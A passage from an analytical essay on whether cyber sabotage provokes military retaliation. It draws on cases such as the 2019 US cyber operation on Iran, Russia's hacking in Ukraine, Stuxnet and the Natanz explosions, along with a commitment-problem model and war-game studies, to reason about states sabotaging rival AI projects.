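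If the strike that killed Panjaki was a reply to the Stryker attack, it would be the first known case of one state answering another's cyber attack with lethal force, but the evidence for this is poor. The Cipher Brief's account of the Stryker attack describes his killing as "earlier", and if he died before 11 March, the strike can't have been a reply. He was also a senior official, and the United States and Israel had been killing his government's leaders since the first day of the war. The finding that no state has answered a cyber attack with force still holds, but it now depends partly on judging motives in a war where both sides were bombing and hacking each other at the same time.

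### A cyber operation in place of air strikes

The best-known case of substitution is the American cyber operation against Iran in June 2019. In the preceding weeks, the United States had sent an aircraft carrier and bombers to the region and blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers. On 20 June, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone worth about $220 million. Donald Trump ordered air strikes on three sites, then called them off. He said he stopped them ten minutes beforehand because a general told him that about 150 people would die, which he thought was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

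Within two days, reports emerged that US Cyber Command had attacked Iran's military computers. One operation damaged the databases that Iran used to track ships, and another disabled systems that controlled missile launchers. Washington also added sanctions. Iran did not respond with force, and the crisis eased. Days later, Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, described the operation as a way to de-escalate, and their war games and survey experiments supported that view.

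The US response to Iran in June 2019 is the strongest evidence that cyber operations can help a leader avoid force, because Trump had approved air strikes before he called them off and the cyber operation went ahead. It is still uncertain how much the cyber option mattered. Trump said he stopped the strikes because of the expected deaths, and he had an election the next year. Press reports at the time said planners had been preparing the cyber operation for weeks, so it might have gone ahead alongside the strikes. Even without a cyber option, Trump might have settled for sanctions instead of force.

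The calm was temporary. In December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States then struck an Iranian-backed militia, and the US embassy in Baghdad was attacked. On 3 January 2020, an American strike killed Qasem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force. Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, injuring more than 100 soldiers, and the United States chose not to retaliate. As far as anyone knows, the cyber operation didn't cause any of this, but it hadn't settled the dispute.

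Almost nothing is public about how Iran's leaders understood the operation. Valeriano and Jensen asked whether the other side would see such moves as an attempt to calm a crisis or as aggression that called for a stronger response. An air force would also want missile systems disabled before a bombing raid, so if Iranian commanders had noticed their systems failing on the night of the cancelled strikes, they could reasonably have concluded that a raid was coming.

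The order of events also limits what we can learn from the case about sabotage of AI projects. In June 2019, the United States hacked Iran in response to the loss of an aircraft, and this response was milder than Iran had reason to expect. Sabotage of an AI project would probably come first, with nothing harsher just before it to make it look restrained.

### Cyber operations in support of force: Ukraine

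Russia's war on Ukraine is the largest test of what happens to cyber operations once a state has decided to use force. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the DCID's incidents between the two countries with a new list of incidents from the months around the full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022.

| | 2000–2020 | 29 November 2021 to 9 May 2022 |
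|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30, of which Russia started 28 | 47, all started by Russia |
| Private targets | 57% | 59.6% |
| Civilian government targets | 32% | 31.9% |
| Military targets | 11% | 8.5% |
| Degradation (damage or destruction) | 29% | About 21%, if it makes up all that was neither disruption nor spying |
| Ukrainian concessions | None | None |

CSIS reported that documented intrusions rose by 75% while their average severity fell, a statistically significant result. The mix of targets hardly changed, and Russia did not noticeably shift its hacking towards the Ukrainian military. None of the earlier operations had scored above 5 on the dataset's ten-point severity scale.

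The 75% figure understates how much the pace increased, from fewer than two incidents a year (30 in 21 years) to about nine a month (47 in a little over five months). Part of the increase must come from better reporting, because CSIS built the wartime list from Ukrainian government and Microsoft reports, which probably included minor incidents that earlier sources missed. More minor incidents would also lower the average severity. Nearly three months of the period on the right of the table came before the invasion, so the table doesn't cleanly compare peace and war.

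Other counts show more destructive attacks around the start of the war, which is compatible with CSIS's findings because such attacks can become more numerous while making up a smaller share of the total. SecurityWeek's *One year of Russia-Ukraine war* reported a finding by the security company Mandiant that Ukraine suffered more destructive cyber attacks in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years. *One Year of Hostilities in Ukraine*, from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), described a very intense first month, mostly of data-wiping attacks, followed by a calmer period. The percentages in the table imply about eight degradation incidents in the 21 years before the war and about ten in the five months around its start. So Russia intensified its cyber operations, especially at the beginning, though the most severe attacks were no more severe than before.

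It is unclear why Russia did not do more. CSIS suggests that Ukraine's defences held, with help from Western companies, and that missiles could wreck infrastructure more easily than code could. It also suggests that Russia may be saving its best malware in case it fights the West directly.

Russia's cyber attacks on Ukraine played a supporting role in an invasion that Vladimir Putin ordered for reasons unrelated to hacking. They may even have hurt the invasion. An article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, which compared this war with those between Israel and Hamas and between Israel and Iran in 2025, noted that significant Russian cyber attacks began a month before the invasion and gave early warning of it. Hamas launched its first cyber attacks 12 minutes after its assault of 7 October 2023, and Israel seems to have waited nearly a week to launch its first in the war with Iran. The article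 found that cyber attacks did not cause escalation in any of the three wars, while physical events such as the attacks on the Kerch bridge did, at least for a while.

### Spillover into NATO countries

The war is also a trigger case, because some of the attacks reached countries that were not fighting. Hours before the invasion, Russian malware disrupted the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. According to CSIS, the attack disrupted more than 30,000 internet connections across Europe, including those of 5,000 wind turbines. A Ukrainian official said the effect in Ukraine was not significant. Investigators also found Russian malware in American electricity infrastructure early in the war, and Google reported that Russian attacks on NATO countries rose by more than 300% between 2020 and 2022.

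No NATO government responded to the Viasat attack with force. Western governments publicly blamed Russia for it in May 2022. They had also responded with public blame, along with sanctions, to NotPetya, Russian malware that was released in Ukraine in 2017 and spread worldwide. Borghard and Lonergan cite an estimated cost of $10 billion for NotPetya, including about $300 million each for the shipping companies Maersk and FedEx.

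Damage from the Viasat and NotPetya attacks spread well beyond Ukraine, which could have caused accidental escalation but didn't. In 2022, though, NATO governments were trying hard to stay out of the war, and the Viasat attack, which cut the remote connection to some wind turbines, gave them little reason to join it. A state already preparing to fight over Taiwan might treat similar damage to its own networks as the start of the war.

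### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while much of the city was dark. Trump said the lights were off "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, America's most senior military officer, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped to "create a pathway" for the force. SecurityWeek relayed a *New York Times* report in which officials said that cyber attacks had cut the power and interfered with air-defence radars. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), former officials and security experts said the blackout looked like a military cyber operation.

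Physical evidence complicates the claim that hackers caused the Caracas blackout. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reported videos and photographs of serious damage to at least three substations. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, noted that the Venezuelan grid had been failing for years and that the raid probably used jamming aircraft and bombs designed to short-circuit power lines. Several of these causes may have worked together. RUSI concluded that even if hackers caused the blackout, the raid depended on disabling air defences, which jamming or bombs could also do.

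Whether or not a cyber attack caused the blackout, cyber operations played a supporting role in the raid, which followed months of military build-up. The one earlier incident that might look like a step in an escalation was a cyber attack on Venezuela's state oil company in December 2025, a week after American forces seized one of its tankers. The company blamed the United States, but nobody has independently confirmed this. Even if the company was right, the United States was the side that went on to use force. Venezuela did not respond militarily and was in no position to do so.

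The opening of the Iran war on 28 February followed the same pattern on a larger scale. According to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, Caine described Cyber Command and Space Command as "first movers" that disrupted Iranian communications before the bombing. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that he gave Cyber Command a continuing role in later phases.

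American officials used to say very little about such operations, but they publicly took credit in both cases, which Lawfare describes as a change of practice. Britain has also become more open. In November 2026, a senior general confirmed that the country was conducting offensive cyber operations, according to Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*.

These cases of hacking in support of an attack could change how governments interpret hacking, though they aren't direct evidence on whether it provokes force. Twice in two months, the United States publicly linked cyber operations to the opening of an attack. RUSI expects China and Russia to study the Venezuelan raid. A Chinese commander whose communications failed during a crisis would now have better reason to think that missiles were on the way, even if the hackers only wanted to delay an AI training run and had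 hit a shared network by mistake.

### The missing case

No case on record involves two nuclear-armed great powers in a militarized crisis. The table lists the role of the cyber operation in each case and the nuclear-armed states that took part.

| Case | Role | Nuclear-armed states involved | Military reply to the cyber operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea on South Korea, 2011 and 2013 | Possible trigger | North Korea | None |
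| Islamic State hackers, 2015 | Trigger, in a war under way | United States | Drone strikes |
| Hamas on Israel, 2019 | Trigger, in fighting under way | Israel (undeclared) | Air strike on one building |
| United States on Iran, 2019 | Substitute | United States | None |
| Iran on Albania, 2022 | Possible trigger | None directly; Albania has nuclear-armed allies | None |
| Russia on Ukraine, 2022 | Support | Russia | None separate from the war |
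| Spillover into NATO countries, 2022 | Possible trigger | Russia, United States, Britain, France | None |
| United States on Venezuela, 2026 | Support | United States | None |
| United States and Israel on Iran, 2026 | Support | United States, Israel (undeclared) | None separate from the war |
| Iran on Stryker, 2026 | Possible trigger, in a war under way | United States | One unverified claim |
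| Iran on France, 2026 | Possible trigger | France | None known |

Of these cases, only the spillover from Ukraine had nuclear-armed states on both sides, and those states were not fighting each other. The United States and Russia have also hacked each other outside any military crisis. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian diplomats, closed two Russian compounds and reportedly decided against a cyber attack in return. In 2018 Cyber Command disrupted the Russian company behind much of the online propaganda, and Russia is not known to have responded with force. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but are not great powers, exchanged missile strikes in May 2025, but that crisis began with a terrorist attack rather than a cyber attack.

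Borghard and Lonergan generally think cyber escalation is unlikely. They would worry if the stakes were high and at least one side wanted to escalate but had no suitable cyber weapon ready, which could push it towards force. They expect this to be rare, because a single cyber incident is unlikely to do enough harm to start an escalation. The attacks on South Korea's banks, Albania's public services and France's supermarkets fit that expectation, since the victims could restore or replace what they lost. The sabotage of nuclear programmes is a harder test of their view.

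## Sabotage of nuclear programmes as the closest precedent

Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sanctions and threats of air strikes, so its leaders clearly valued the programme highly. ISSF, an online forum that reviews research on international security, published an estimate that Iran and its attackers both valued the programme at about $10 billion a year. Those attackers sabotaged it for more than a decade and eventually bombed it. Iran is therefore the best available guide to how a state might react if a rival sabotaged an AI project that the state expected to decide its future power.

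### Stuxnet and what it achieved

Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, uses fast-spinning centrifuges to concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or, at much higher concentrations, for bombs. To stop the plant, the Bush administration could back an Israeli air strike or keep negotiating, which might not satisfy Israel and would give Iran time. The administration disliked both options, and according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), George W. Bush asked for a third. US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation, which the United States and Israel developed under the name Olympic Games and which used the Stuxnet malware. Its planners therefore meant Stuxnet to replace, or at least postpone, an air strike.

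An early version of Stuxnet, active by late 2007, secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in one part of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) noted that this could damage many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

The better-known version attacked the centrifuge motors. For 15 minutes it sped them up from their normal 1,064 hertz towards 1,410, close to the speed at which the aluminium tubes would break apart. About 27 days later it slowed them drastically for 50 minutes, then returned them to normal speed, and after another 27 days it started again. During the attacks, the control room saw readings that the malware had recorded earlier, during normal operation.

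In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 then installed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggested that Stuxnet had broken them. This type of centrifuge fails often, at up to 10% a year, so the plant seems to have had about a year's normal breakages in a few months. The evidence against Stuxnet is circumstantial. The speeds in its code match this centrifuge almost exactly, but Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the makes of motor controller that the code looked for. Output of enriched uranium rose during those months, perhaps because the operators hurried to replace the broken machines.

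At first, Iranian managers blamed their own staff. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) describes recriminations, shutdowns and the firing of scientists. The planners intended this. One participant said they expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". Then a coding error let Stuxnet spread outside Iran, and security researchers in Belarus found it in 2010.

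On 23 November 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that his staff had stopped it from doing harm. Within a week, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that the virus had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". By then Iran had replaced the broken machines. Stuxnet is therefore evidence of how a government reacts when it learns late about damage it has mostly repaired, and restraint is easier then than when a government discovers an attack in progress.

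Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, according to David Sanger's 2012 reporting for the *New York Times*. The political scientist Jon Lindsay found at best a "temporary slow-down", as quoted by the Cato Institute. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) argues that the 2009 version may have helped Iran on balance. It exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013).

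Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. It might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so the growth doesn't prove that the operation failed. But if the setback was small, Iran's restraint is weak evidence of how a state would react to losing several years of progress.

Vićić and colleagues argue that hidden sabotage can also work by making a government doubt its own engineers. In their formal model, a target abandons a project because it keeps failing and sanctions make it expensive to continue. The effect fades once the target suspects sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks a design has a 50% chance of being sound, and that a sound design fails a test 20% of the time and an unsound one 80%. After one failure, its confidence in the design drops to 20%. If it also thinks there is a 50% chance that a saboteur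 would have made any design fail, its confidence drops only to 40%.

In the extreme case of this model, sabotage gains the attacker nothing, but the attacker has to continue anyway. If it stopped, the target would see fewer failures, still blame some of them on sabotage, and become more confident in its programme than ever. This is a problem for sabotage-based deterrence, in which each side advertises its readiness to sabotage. Sabotage would still do physical damage, but the advertising would remove much of the target's doubt about its own programme.

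### Iran's replies in cyberspace

Iran did not use military force over Stuxnet, but it built up its hacking forces, and two attacks in 2012 look like retaliation. In August, a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. From September, hackers repeatedly flooded American banks' websites with traffic.

The connection to Stuxnet is plausible but uncertain. A 2013 document from the US National Security Agency, later leaked, described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. But it compared the Aramco attack with a data-wiping attack on Iran's own oil industry four months earlier. The European Union had also just imposed an embargo on Iranian oil, so Iran had several reasons to attack a rival oil producer. If the Aramco attack was a reply to Stuxnet, it came 21 months after Iran publicly acknowledged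 the virus, which is outside the incident dataset's one-year window.

Beckerman (2022), in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?*, used Shamoon as a case study because Iran and Saudi Arabia were bitter rivals who already backed opposing sides in other countries' conflicts. No spiral towards war followed, though one might expect a destructive cyber attack to start one between such rivals. She concluded that fears of such a spiral are largely unfounded, except that cyber operations that threaten foreign leaders' political survival may be unexpectedly provocative. This exception could apply to a government that had staked its authority on a technological race.

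Sabotage was only part of the campaign against Iran. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. In February 2012, Israel blamed Iran for bomb attacks on Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. If these attacks were retaliation, Iran was responding in kind to both the killings and the hacking.

### The explosions at Natanz and the move to 60%

In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit enrichment to 3.67% and shrink its stockpile in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began breaking the limits one by one in 2019.

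On 2 July 2020, an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled new centrifuges. Iranian officials called it sabotage, and suspicion fell on Israel. On 11 April 2021, another explosion cut the power to the plant's underground halls while centrifuges were spinning. Early Israeli press reports described a cyber attack, but later accounts pointed to explosives. Neither incident clearly counts as cyber sabotage, but both resemble it politically because they were covert and no government officially claimed them.

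Two days after the second explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, and it began that week. Its president, Hassan Rouhani, presented the decision as a response to the attack. Talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had opened in Vienna a few days before the explosion, so Iran may also have wanted bargaining leverage. Still, the timing makes this the clearest case of Iran responding to sabotage, and it did so by pushing the programme further. This response does not count as intensification or escalation as defined here, but it left the saboteurs facing a more dangerous programme.

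### Open force in 2025 and 2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the war of June 2025, according to Metro Vaartha's *ഇറാൻ ആണവപദ്ധതിയിൽ ആശങ്കയുമായി യുഎൻ*. Weapons need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work comes before 60%.

Israel started bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. It struck nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel and attacked an American air base in Qatar the day after the American strikes. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

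The 12 days of bombing did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. A longer campaign began in February 2026, also over Iran's alleged work on nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that by June the inspectors had no information on the enriched uranium stockpile. In August, experts said that the main sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough 60% enriched uranium for up to 10 bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

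In June 2025 Iran declared an enrichment plant, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* reported in November 2026 that the inspectors still didn't know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material. That month Iran refused to resume inspections until its security concerns were dealt with. Lebanon 24's *طهران تربط التفتيش النووي بضمانات أمنية.. والوكالة الدولية تحذّر* reported that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, now thought it necessary to study leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

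### Whether sabotage delayed force, replaced it or led up to it

| Date | Act against the programme | What Iran did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | Stuxnet | Replaced the centrifuges; probably attacked American banks and perhaps Saudi Aramco in reply |
| July 2020 | Explosion at the Natanz workshop | Blamed sabotage and planned a new workshop underground |
| April 2021 | Explosion that cut the power at Natanz | Began enriching to 60% |
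| June 2025 | Israeli and American air strikes | Fired missiles at Israel and an American base; kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| From February 2026 | Second air campaign | Still refused inspections of the bombed sites in November |

Iran used military force against the attackers after they bombed its nuclear programme, but not after they sabotaged it. The target and the attackers were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that a government may tolerate covert sabotage of a programme it would fight over if a rival bombed it. But the air strikes also did far more damage and killed hundreds of people, and Iran might have responded the same way to sabotage on that scale.

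About 15 years passed between the breakages at Natanz and the first Israeli air strikes there. Stuxnet probably explains only a little of that delay. It gave Washington an alternative to an air strike to offer Israel, and it may have slowed enrichment for a year or two. The 2015 agreement did more to delay the strikes, because it removed most of the enriched uranium and limited the centrifuges for as long as Iran complied.

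The states behind Stuxnet later bombed the plant they had sabotaged. Sabotage therefore did not replace force in the end, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to do so for AI projects.

Sabotage also arguably led to force. The explosion of April 2021 was at least part of the reason Iran started enriching to 60%, and the resulting stockpile became one of the main reasons for the strikes of 2025. Iran had been breaking the agreement's limits since 2019 and might have moved to 60% anyway, so I would not put much weight on this link. The evidence is stronger that sabotage left Iran able and willing to continue, and that the force came from its rivals, not from Iran, when they decided it was too close to a bomb.

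### Attacks on other nuclear programmes

Other nuclear programmes help show when states go beyond sabotage. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They tested which features of the two countries made either more likely.

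States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme if the two had already fought each other, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign-policy interests were very different. All three make a rival's bomb more frightening. For past fighting, the estimated effect is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so it is very likely positive, but its size is uncertain. FORRT's catalogue of attempts to reproduce published research records, in its entry *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, that another team obtained the same figures from the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the pattern holds in new cases. Israel and Iran do fit it well.

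In the 2009 working paper that preceded the article, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that states would accept substantial costs if they felt threatened enough. This doesn't entirely fit the case histories. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann writes that American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military costs were too high. The two findings may be compatible, because the data include plans that a government seriously considered and then dropped. If fear of retaliation stopped a strike at the last moment, the case would still count as one in which a state wanted to attack.

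The dataset covers decisions to attack but not the targets' responses, so it can't be used to calculate how often targets retaliated. Most of the attacks also took place during wars. In the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear research. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, when they were already at war.

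Israel carried out the two best-known surprise raids on nuclear sites in countries it was not fighting at the time. It destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor that had not started operating in 2007. Neither Iraq nor Syria responded promptly with force. Iraq was busy fighting Iran. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's Dimona nuclear site in return, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union wanted to help. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but missed. Syria bulldozed the remains of its reactor, and Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018, which spared Syria a public humiliation.

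If the strikes of June 2025 count as a third case, the target responded promptly in one of three. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but the country that did respond promptly, Iran, had a large missile force and no other war to fight.

### The commitment problem

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of a rival's future power drives attacks on nuclear programmes. The theory behind this is the commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in 1995 and Robert Powell developed in 2006. A state that expects to become weaker might prefer a peaceful deal today, but its rival cannot credibly promise to honour that deal after growing stronger. The declining state may therefore attack while its chances are still good.

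Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and a war after the shift in power with a lower probability q. A war settles the division permanently and costs c in every period from then on. Each state gives the next period a weight of d, so a payment of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − d).

Attacking now is worth (p − c)/(1 − d) to the declining state. If it waits, its rival can concede at most the whole prize today, which is worth 1. After the shift, the rival has no reason to concede more than the decliner could get by fighting, which is q − c in each period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(q − c)/(1 − d). The first value is larger than the second when

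p − d·q > (1 − d)(1 + c).

Take p = 0.6, d = 0.9 and c = 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.11.

| Chance of winning after the shift (q) | p − d·q | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.6 | Attack |
| 0.58 | 0.078 | 5.0 | 5.32 | Wait |

The break-even value of q is about 0.54. With these numbers, a state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 60% to 50% should attack, even if its rival offers it everything today, while a state that expects a fall to only 58% should wait.

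Sabotage can affect this choice by limiting how far the decliner expects its future chances to fall. If hackers could hold those chances at 58% when they would otherwise drop to 50%, the decliner would no longer gain by attacking, and sabotage would have replaced force. If the target repairs the damage, the expected fall returns and so does the reason to attack, which is roughly what happened with Iran. Studies of other programmes, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research project, are consistent with this. They found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to nuclear weapons and drops sharply once it has them.

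In the first row of the table, the rising state, by contrast, does better by waiting. Its chance of winning today is 40%, so fighting now is worth (0.4 − 0.1)/0.1 = 3. If it gives up the whole prize today and then collects its larger share after the shift, 0.6 in each period, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6/0.1 = 5.4. A longer delay reduces that value, but the rising state could give up everything for six periods and still do better than by fighting. It therefore has good reason to tolerate sabotage that only slows it down, as Iran did, and to improve its protection in the meantime.

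That reason disappears if the state expects sabotage to stop its project for good, because the share it is waiting for would never come. If its rival keeps building while its own project stands still, it becomes the declining state, and the same condition may give it a reason to attack. Successful sabotage could therefore be more dangerous than sabotage that does little. Iran's case cannot test this, because nothing short of bombing came close to stopping its programme.

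The model simplifies by assuming that both sides know the odds and that a war settles the dispute permanently. The war of June 2025 did not settle it, since the attackers were bombing again eight months later. A government that expects a strike to gain it only a few months has less reason to launch one. The growing threat from Iran's programme also does not fully explain the timing of the war. In 2024 Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally. Israel's p was therefore unusually high in 2025 and likely to fall as Iran rebuilt, which would be a reason to attack even if Iran's programme had not grown at all.

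### A target much weaker than its attackers

Iran had no nuclear weapons, and in the model its military weakness could also matter a great deal. With the same d and c, a state whose chance of winning is 11% or less never gains by attacking, even if it expects that chance to fall to zero. Iran could hardly have rated its chances against the United States above 11%, so its restraint after Stuxnet may have had nothing to do with the sabotage being done by computer.

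The United States and China are much closer in strength. A state with a 40% chance of winning today would gain by attacking if it expected its chance to fall below about 32%. Nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to attack because they increase the losses from war. If the expected fall is from 40% to 30%, attacking is no longer worthwhile once those losses reach 30% of the prize in every period, and the losses from a nuclear war would be far greater. Neither consideration applied to Iran, and it is hard to predict which would matter more in a crisis over Taiwan.

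Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber capabilities slightly favour the strong over the weak and are most attractive when deterrence is intact. On that view, the attackers could risk using Stuxnet partly because Iran was in no position to start a war over it.

States have considered attacking the nuclear programmes of stronger opponents but have usually held back. Fuhrmann describes how Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. He thinks war would possibly, perhaps probably, have followed. In 1969, when China already had the bomb and the two armies were clashing on their border, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it. As with the incident datasets, the operations that went ahead were mostly the ones that looked safe.

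The closest case is from the early 1960s, when John F. Kennedy's administration looked for ways to stop China from getting the bomb. Its options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland to destroy key plants. American officials chose not to attack, partly because of the military costs, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

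## War games and survey experiments

No government has yet had to decide how to respond after a rival of similar strength sabotaged a project it considered vital. But researchers can use war games and survey experiments to put people in situations like this.

### What each method can show

In a war game, people play the governments in an invented crisis and decide what to do. The organisers can recruit officials who might advise a real president, and give them hours to argue over a detailed scenario. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, argue that such games can be more realistic than surveys, since real leaders also decide in groups and with advisers.

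War games take a lot of time and people, so researchers have few to compare, and these usually differ in several ways at once. If players hold back in one game and attack in another, the reason could be the scenario, the adversary or the players. Secrecy is another problem. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, argue that knowledge about cyber weapons is so divided among different groups that the scenarios are worse and the data less useful.

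In a survey experiment, many people read a short description of a crisis, and researchers randomly assign which version of one detail each person sees. If half the respondents read that hackers wrecked a power station and the other half read that bombers did, any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from that detail. This makes surveys better than games at isolating a cause. But respondents answer alone and within minutes, and few of them would ever advise a president.

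Public opinion still matters if leaders pay attention to it. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of support for retaliation, cites research suggesting that public support for a conflict can encourage governments to join it and public opposition can restrain them. It is much less clear how far this applies to China's leaders, who don't face competitive elections.

### Games with American officials

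Between 2011 and 2016, the US Naval War College held a series of strategic games, each with 150 to 200 American officials and experts. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six of them. Players could use any tool of government to resolve the crisis. The players, the adversary and the intensity of the crisis changed from game to game.

In five of the six games, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had already caused destruction. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyber attack. Players repeatedly said they feared escalation, and some said cyber attacks could "lead to nuclear war".

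Yet none of these American teams chose to respond to cyber attacks, although the simulated adversary launched large ones in all six games. The worst had effects on a nuclear scale in allied countries. The organisers told the players who was responsible, so doubt about the attacker's identity can't explain the lack of response. One player said that cyber was "different psychologically".

These attacks were far more severe than any in the incident datasets, so the games extend the evidence of restraint to attacks no state has yet suffered. However, some scenarios had turned into armed conflict, and a team that was already fighting may have seen little point in responding separately to the hacking.

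Schneider suggested several explanations. The United States may hold back because it depends heavily on computer networks and has enough economic and military power to use other means. American officers may also have extended the taboo on nuclear weapons to cyber weapons, partly because the command in charge of nuclear forces used to oversee cyber operations too. Or attacks on computers may not provoke the gut reaction that physical threats do. The last explanation should apply to people everywhere, including Chinese leaders. The others are mostly about the United States and are little help in predicting how Beijing would react to sabotage.

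The exception was a game in which the American team's leader tried to "escalate to dominate" with cyber attacks on civilian and military targets, followed by a large conventional offensive. Schneider concluded that a leader's personality and appetite for risk matter a great deal. The opening of the 2026 war on Iran, when Cyber Command disrupted Iranian communications before the bombing, resembled this game more than the other five.

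### A US–China game in the South China Sea

"Island Intercept", a game by Benjamin Jensen and David Banks, comes closer to a Taiwan crisis. Players represented the United States or China in a worsening dispute in the South China Sea. Research reviews often list the same study as the Berkeley simulations of 2016. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the report in 2018, according to *Wargaming research*, a page from the project's team.

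In the game described in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* (Fischerkeller 2021), each player had cards for diplomatic, military and cyber actions. Most of the cyber cards let players spy on the opponent or quietly weaken its forces. An umpire rolled a die to decide whether each action succeeded, then sent the players a report before the next turn. Over eight games of three turns each, both sides were less aggressive than the designers had expected.

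Jensen and Banks reported the results in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog. The players, a mix of military officers and students, often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Those playing China preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. This is evidence of how officers and students expect Beijing to behave, but Chinese leaders might behave differently.

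Jensen and Banks then turned the game into a survey of 800 people. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred offensive cyber operations. A companion game called "Netwar", about a government fighting its domestic opponents, had more mixed results. In a follow-up survey on that scenario, authoritarian governments escalated to cyber measures 35% of the time, compared with 18% for democracies.

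Jensen and Banks concluded that cyber operations may moderate international crises. But they found that players were more likely to use military, economic or diplomatic measures before turning to cyber attacks. The players were therefore showing restraint about hacking, rather than using it in place of force to avoid a war.

### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

Schneider and colleagues tried to combine the realism of a game with the random assignment of an experiment. In their game, 580 people formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented country. A neighbouring nuclear power of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region and taken control of the region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

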